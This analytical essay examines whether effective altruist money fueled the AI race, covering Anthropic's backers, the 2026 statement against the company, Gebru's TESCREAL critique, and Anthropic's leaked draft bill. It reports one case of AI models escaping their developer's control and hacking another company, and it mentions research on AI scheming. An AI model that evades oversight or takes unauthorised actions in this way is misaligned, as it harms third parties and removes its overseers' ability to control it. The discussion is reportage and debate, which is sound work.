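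Effective altruist money helped create Anthropic, one of the race's strongest competitors, but the case that it helped start the race rests on a single grant to OpenAI. Anthropic's backers didn't pay for GPT-2 or GPT-3, which came out before the company existed. Anthropic trained the first version of its own model, Claude, in spring 2022, but kept it for research and released it only after ChatGPT was out.

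### Would it have happened anyway?

Hao came to disagree with Amodei's circle, who expected another company to scale language models soon if they didn't. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, but its leaders wouldn't commit to one giant model. A Chinese AI researcher told her that nobody in China would have received $1 billion, let alone ten times that, without a clear account of what the technology would look like and be good for. She concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors weren't willing to spend without limit until ChatGPT showed that people wanted the product. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought such a product forward by at least a few years.

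Hao's evidence is persuasive about the spending but less so about the technology. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type, but other companies had already passed GPT-2. Nvidia and Google did so with models of about 8 and 11 billion parameters, and Microsoft had set a new record of 17 billion by February 2020. These companies had raised the record elevenfold in the year after GPT-2. At that rate, a model as large as GPT-3 would have arrived in early 2021, less than a year after GPT-3 did. All of these models followed GPT-2, however, and might have come more slowly if OpenAI had not shown what larger models could do.

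Building a large research model also doesn't by itself start a commercial race. If Hao is right that ChatGPT moved the executives, then the decision to release it matters as much as the earlier decision to scale, and OpenAI made that decision under Altman after Amodei had left. Google had the engineers to build something similar but was in no hurry to sell it. It therefore seems plausible that the commercial race would have started a year or more later without the safety movement's people and money, but not that nobody would ever have built these models.

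Some safety researchers doubt that a delay would have helped. They argue that chips improve every year whether or not anyone trains large models on them, so companies that started later would have had far more computing power available, and AI might have gone from weak to dangerous in a much shorter time. They call this buildup of unused computing power a hardware overhang. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI, has guessed that avoiding such a jump was worth more than all the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Altman has made a similar argument.

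This argument is weak because it assumes the chips would have come anyway. Orders from AI companies led Nvidia to invest in better chips and make more of them, so if ChatGPT had come later, developers would also have had less hardware to catch up with. One defender of the laboratories conceded this in a discussion of Ellen's case, but still thought that an early start made the rise more gradual. Altman himself later tried to raise money in the United Arab Emirates to expand chip production, which is hard to reconcile with a worry about too much computing power arriving too quickly.

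This disagreement stems from another about how to make AI safe. People who expect to learn mainly by working with real systems want as many years as possible with models that are capable but not yet dangerous, which an early start gives them. People who think the problem needs theory first, or that nobody can solve it, would prefer a delay. Karnofsky, who oversaw the grant to OpenAI, has accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, other things being equal.

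Another defence is that the race is better with careful companies in front. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made this argument when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. He thinks a leading AI company can do good that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in how to test for dangers, producing credible evidence of them and supporting regulation. He expects these benefits to outweigh what Anthropic adds to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. He also feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

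Although he was about to join Anthropic, Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in that. He believes no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thinks the benefits don't justify trying, and that the only possible excuse is that someone else will do it anyway. He would support an enforced global halt, and thinks Anthropic may one day have to leave the race even if its competitors don't.

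Carlsmith and Ellen mostly answer different questions. Carlsmith takes OpenAI and Google as they were in 2025 and asks whether the world is better with Anthropic competing against them. Ellen asks whether those competitors would have been racing in 2025 if Anthropic's founders had behaved differently in 2019. Both could be right, in which case Anthropic would be a useful response to a danger its founders helped create.

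### The safety movement turns on Anthropic

By November 2026 many people in the safety movement had come to share part of Gebru's complaint. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The same organisation had arranged the 2023 statement on extinction, which Amodei signed. The new statement's signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

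*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' specific charges about Anthropic's recent conduct. They say the company presented self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. They also say that in February 2026 it weakened its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, by dropping its promises to pause on its own. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the center's own newsletter, reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November.

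Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement by name. Its general defence, which a spokesperson gave to Nolan in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), was that it had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer could succeed commercially. NPR reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that Amodei promised on the day of the share sale to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. He had argued in September that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, that building too fast was reckless, and that Anthropic had sought "a middle way".

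There is some evidence for a race to the top. After Anthropic published its scaling policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar ones. Anthropic's example wasn't the only cause, because the British government had asked leading companies for such policies before its AI summit, though Anthropic had lobbied for the idea there. Even CA23, a severe critic, thinks the company has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices (*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, 2026). But this influence depends on rivals copying burdensome commitments, and Anthropic has now dropped the most burdensome one. CA23 also expects Anthropic to be less than a month ahead of its competitors when it most needs time for safety research, which would leave little time for the pause that might justify the racing.

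Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, criticized the excuse in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posting as So8res (2026). He described AI leaders as saying that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He isn't certain that this is wrong, but he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the situation that forces the choice.

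The statement's main point matches Gebru's charge that a company has used talk of safety to gain money and power while helping to drive a race. It rejects Anthropic's bid for power "in the name of the greater good", which sounds much like her description of effective altruism. The signatories include Émile Torres, her co-author on TESCREAL; Rumman Chowdhury, a well-known AI ethics researcher; and Irving, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had urged DeepMind to scale. Gebru's name isn't among those displayed on the statement's site.

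Their reasons differ, though. The signatories object to Anthropic's race because they think self-improving AI might escape human control, a fear that Gebru regards as part of the problem. They don't mention effective altruism, data workers, artists or discrimination. They criticize one company for failing to live up to its safety ideals, whereas Gebru criticized the ideals themselves in 2022. If Anthropic could prove that its systems would stay under control, many of the signatories would lose their strongest objection, but Gebru would still object to how much power the company had.

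## Does effective altruist funding make AI safety serve companies and billionaires?

The safety researchers who signed the November statement against Anthropic belong to a field that some of Anthropic's early investors helped fund. Their signing suggests that researchers don't simply say what suits their donors, though donors can shape a field without buying anyone's opinions. Gebru also argues that AI safety ends up helping the powerful because its funders share an ideology and because warnings of extinction work as advertising.

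### A field with few donors

Effective altruists provide only a small part of the world's money for global health or animal welfare, but they dominate the funding of AI safety, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity* in the news outlet Transformer. Coefficient Giving alone gave more than $205 million for work on advanced AI in roughly the two years from January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is also its own main funder.

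Donors linked to effective altruism also pay for much of the AI safety training. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, and ARENA, which teaches technical skills, both rely on a small number of these donors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. A few grantmakers therefore have considerable influence over who enters the field.

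Many of these people also know each other. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, has a founder and several researchers from leading AI companies. It has also hired from Coefficient and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano founded. Christiano later led safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith. Still, an evaluator who finds a fault in a company's model may be criticising friends or former colleagues.

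Donors can influence research without telling anyone what to find, by paying for more places in the lines of research they think are promising. Students apply for the places, academics offer to supervise them, and some of the students later advise the donors. Critics think something like this happened with mechanistic interpretability, one kind of research into models' inner workings. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, explained its appeal to academics: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Other language researchers complain that the newcomers ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover old methods.

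Hendrycks's complaint is the closest thing here to evidence that donors' money serves a particular company, since Anthropic benefits if charities train people in interpretability, a focus of its own research. But it is one informed person's opinion. Interpretability could be popular because researchers find it interesting, and Google DeepMind, which doesn't need effective altruists' grants, also invested in it before cutting back some of the work.

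A closed community may also misread its results. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims, with attempts about fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into the apes' behaviour. According to the paper, most of the studies that report scheming were written by a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected AGI soon. These critics take the danger of scheming seriously and want stricter research methods.

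Defenders of the donors can reply that there was hardly a field to capture when the donors arrived. Until recently most academics saw alignment, the effort to make AI act in accordance with human values, as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal. Federal agencies still show little interest in it. Effective altruists paid for this work when few others would. That explains why researchers depend on their money, but it doesn't make the dependence harmless, because a researcher whose likely funders all take one view of the danger has little reason to spend years checking whether that view is wrong.

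For many researchers, the alternative to charitable funding has been a job at an AI company, where the pressure is more direct. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before publication, and that most of their comments were about how the work would look. Charitable money gives researchers some distance from this pressure, but not complete distance, because Moskovitz's money went to both Anthropic and Coefficient.

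### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru thinks these donors and the companies want much the same future. She and Torres set out this view in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (First Monday, 2024). The acronym covers seven movements or beliefs. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology. Extropians and cosmists hope humanity will settle space and create new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and rationalists are the community Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning. The other two are effective altruism and longtermism.

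The argument begins with eugenics. As Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises it, Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. In the 1990s, genetic engineering raised the possibility of improving people within a single generation instead, and a second wave of eugenics began. Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists and connect the other six movements to transhumanism. They say that the old prejudices survive in a preoccupation with IQ, and they quote offensive statements by leading figures.

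Gebru and Torres then connect this history to AGI. In their account, the same people promise that a superior being will bring utopia and warn that it may bring extinction, and they use both prospects as reasons for the right people to build it. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have contributed tens of billions of dollars. Gebru and Torres allow that many people who work on AGI don't hold the ideology, but they believe it still drives the race to build AGI.

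On its page about its paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru's institute, DAIR, accuses the movement to build AGI of "using the language of 'safety' and 'benefiting humanity' to evade accountability". A company can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products, and if it describes its software as a kind of person, people may overlook those who built it.

Gebru and Torres end the paper by arguing that engineers test a product against its purpose, so nobody can design a complete set of tests for a system meant to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which researchers can develop safety procedures.

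The historical argument's main weakness is that a belief's origins don't show whether it is true. Galton also developed correlation and regression, which researchers use to measure bias in AI, and his involvement doesn't make those measurements wrong. Even if every link from Galton to OpenAI holds, the links don't show whether an advanced AI would escape human control. The history matters more to trust. If the people directing this money hold racist views about intelligence, others have good reason not to let them decide whose interests count. Showing that they hold such views takes evidence about their present views and decisions, and quotations from a few prominent figures are weak evidence about everyone else in seven movements.

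Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the seven don't form one ideology. The article appeared in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and mostly responds to Torres's own essays. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to enhance humanity or settle space. The label also covers Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks delay will lead to deaths. Brennan grants that the two men share assumptions outsiders may miss, such as the belief that AI will largely determine the future, much as Republicans and Democrats share a belief in elections. So the label can help explain what these people take for granted, but not whether they want to speed AI up or stop it.

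Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whatever their philosophy, someone who believes AI could cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. This is right if the risk is large. But if the risk is one in a million, only someone who gives enormous weight to future generations would put it ahead of poverty, so philosophy matters too.

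None of these objections applies to the engineering argument, which doesn't depend on Galton. The argument's limit is that a narrow purpose makes a system easier to test but isn't necessarily a good one. In her own work, Gebru objects to facial recognition even when it makes no errors, though it is a defined task.

### Are the warnings marketing?

On 29 September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump at the White House. Two days later Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that executives were selling "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that courts would not hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, which usually means that companies have shaped the rules meant to restrain them.

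That November, in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), a podcast episode, Gebru said the "coded message" of these warnings was that the people giving them are the good guys, and that the machine god will bring utopia if they control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had grown louder because they were preparing to sell shares and wanted defence contracts. She also said that "they're using it as an excuse not to IPO", although Anthropic listed its shares two weeks later. Her theory is hard to test because the same warnings are supposed both to help companies sell shares and to give them an excuse not to.

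Her description of the systems as faulty is accurate but incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped human control and hacked another company on their own, according to AP's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026). The hack is evidence that the models' power isn't just an advertiser's exaggeration. It shows that a system can be both unreliable and powerful, and that the unreliability of a powerful system is part of the danger. It doesn't show that AI will cause extinction.

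The announcement also gives some support to Gebru's charge about accountability. OpenAI blamed rogue models for the attack, but its own staff had built and trained them and decided what they could access. If an ordinary program had caused the same damage, most people would have asked first about the company's precautions.

The strongest evidence that the fear is sincere came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned and left the industry after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that he thought their safety work was too weak to withstand the commercial pressure, though he didn't call it fake. He said that his colleagues could see the hazards but carried on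 because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether current work would lead to one. Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, and his sincerity doesn't make it correct. But it would be strange for a company to promote itself, shortly before selling shares, by announcing that it doesn't know how to make its main product safe.

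Gebru's recollections are also evidence that the fear did not begin as marketing. She told Duran that in 2015, years before companies were selling chatbots like ChatGPT, she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI more than climate change, and he answered that only AI could kill every human.

Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, a media scholar at Boston College, argues that such warnings advertise the technology whether or not anyone intends it. Customers will assume that something able to end civilisation can also handle everyday tasks such as email, and investors who have spent hundreds of billions of dollars need to believe that they are buying something extraordinary. On this view, companies can profit from the belief even if everyone who expresses it is sincere. They may hire people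 who hold it, and investors may reward the firms that express it most vividly, so it spreads further than the evidence alone would take it.

A speaker's policy demands are a better guide to whether a warning serves AI companies than how frightened the speaker sounds. Connor Leahy, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Democracy Now! that governments should "criminalize the creation of superintelligence" as they would a private nuclear bomb. Krueger, who also founded the nonprofit Evitable, called for moratoriums in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI*. If governments did what either man wants, the companies would lose the product that justifies their value. An executive who describes the same danger but asks for voluntary standards deserves more suspicion, because the company would give up little by adopting them.

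Some sceptics about superintelligence also reject the commercial explanation. The day after Coxon resigned, the computer scientist Newport argued in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the danger comes from a narrow class of agents, which companies equip with hacking tools and leave to run for days with few safety checks. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on their expected revenue. His guess, which is close to the TESCREAL thesis, is that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in technological salvation. If he is right about the revenue, ideology explains the companies' conduct better than greed does. But his claim about revenue is doubtful, because a company hoping to sell AI that does a person's job needs agents that can work unsupervised for long periods.

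### Anthropic's draft law

The best test of the regulatory capture charge came in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Outside evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, though the companies could pay them.

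Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, gives the fullest account of their objections. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The court would also have to weigh how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

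Both bills would override state laws on the most advanced models, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

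Hashim says the draft has good provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research, and that these improve on the FRONTIER Act. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the rest was defensive, because Anthropic worried more that the government would use its power to enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would have too little power to enforce them against everyone. Hashim notes that the executive branch had already targeted the company. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

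This is good evidence for part of what Gebru said. Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe, drafted a law that would make it hard for officials to stop its products, and its reputation for safety helped get the proposal considered. But Congress had not passed the draft, so it shows only an attempt at regulatory capture. The draft would also leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place, so it doesn't show Anthropic escaping the existing laws that matter most to AI ethics researchers.

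The reaction is evidence against the claim that effective altruist money makes AI safety serve the companies. Hashim attacked Anthropic in Transformer, which depends on Coefficient for funding, and the other leading critics also came from the world of AI safety. They were angry because they took the extinction warnings seriously and wanted a law that matched them. They may be less independent than they look, since criticising Anthropic for too little caution fits the donors' own view of the danger. Transformer's article on insularity is stronger evidence of independence, because it criticises the field that Coefficient funds.

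### Community-rooted technology

Gebru wants to change who pays for AI and who owns it. In June 2026 she told Satyanarayana (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026) that research incentives should no longer come from corporations or the military. Asked what made her optimistic, she named Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation in New Zealand that builds language-revival tools on a small budget. It also built its own computing cluster, a sort of small data centre, instead of renting machines from Google or Amazon. DAIR has tried to adopt some of its practices.

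Te Hiku's work fits the proposal in the TESCREAL paper, because people can check whether a language tool does its job. It also addresses Gebru's complaint about power, since Te Hiku owns the machines its tools run on. It addresses the problem of funding less well. DAIR itself has relied on grants from Ford and MacArthur, so it also depends on large donors, though they have different priorities. Te Hiku could also succeed completely without making OpenAI or Anthropic less powerful. Restraining those companies would still take laws, which they would try to help write.
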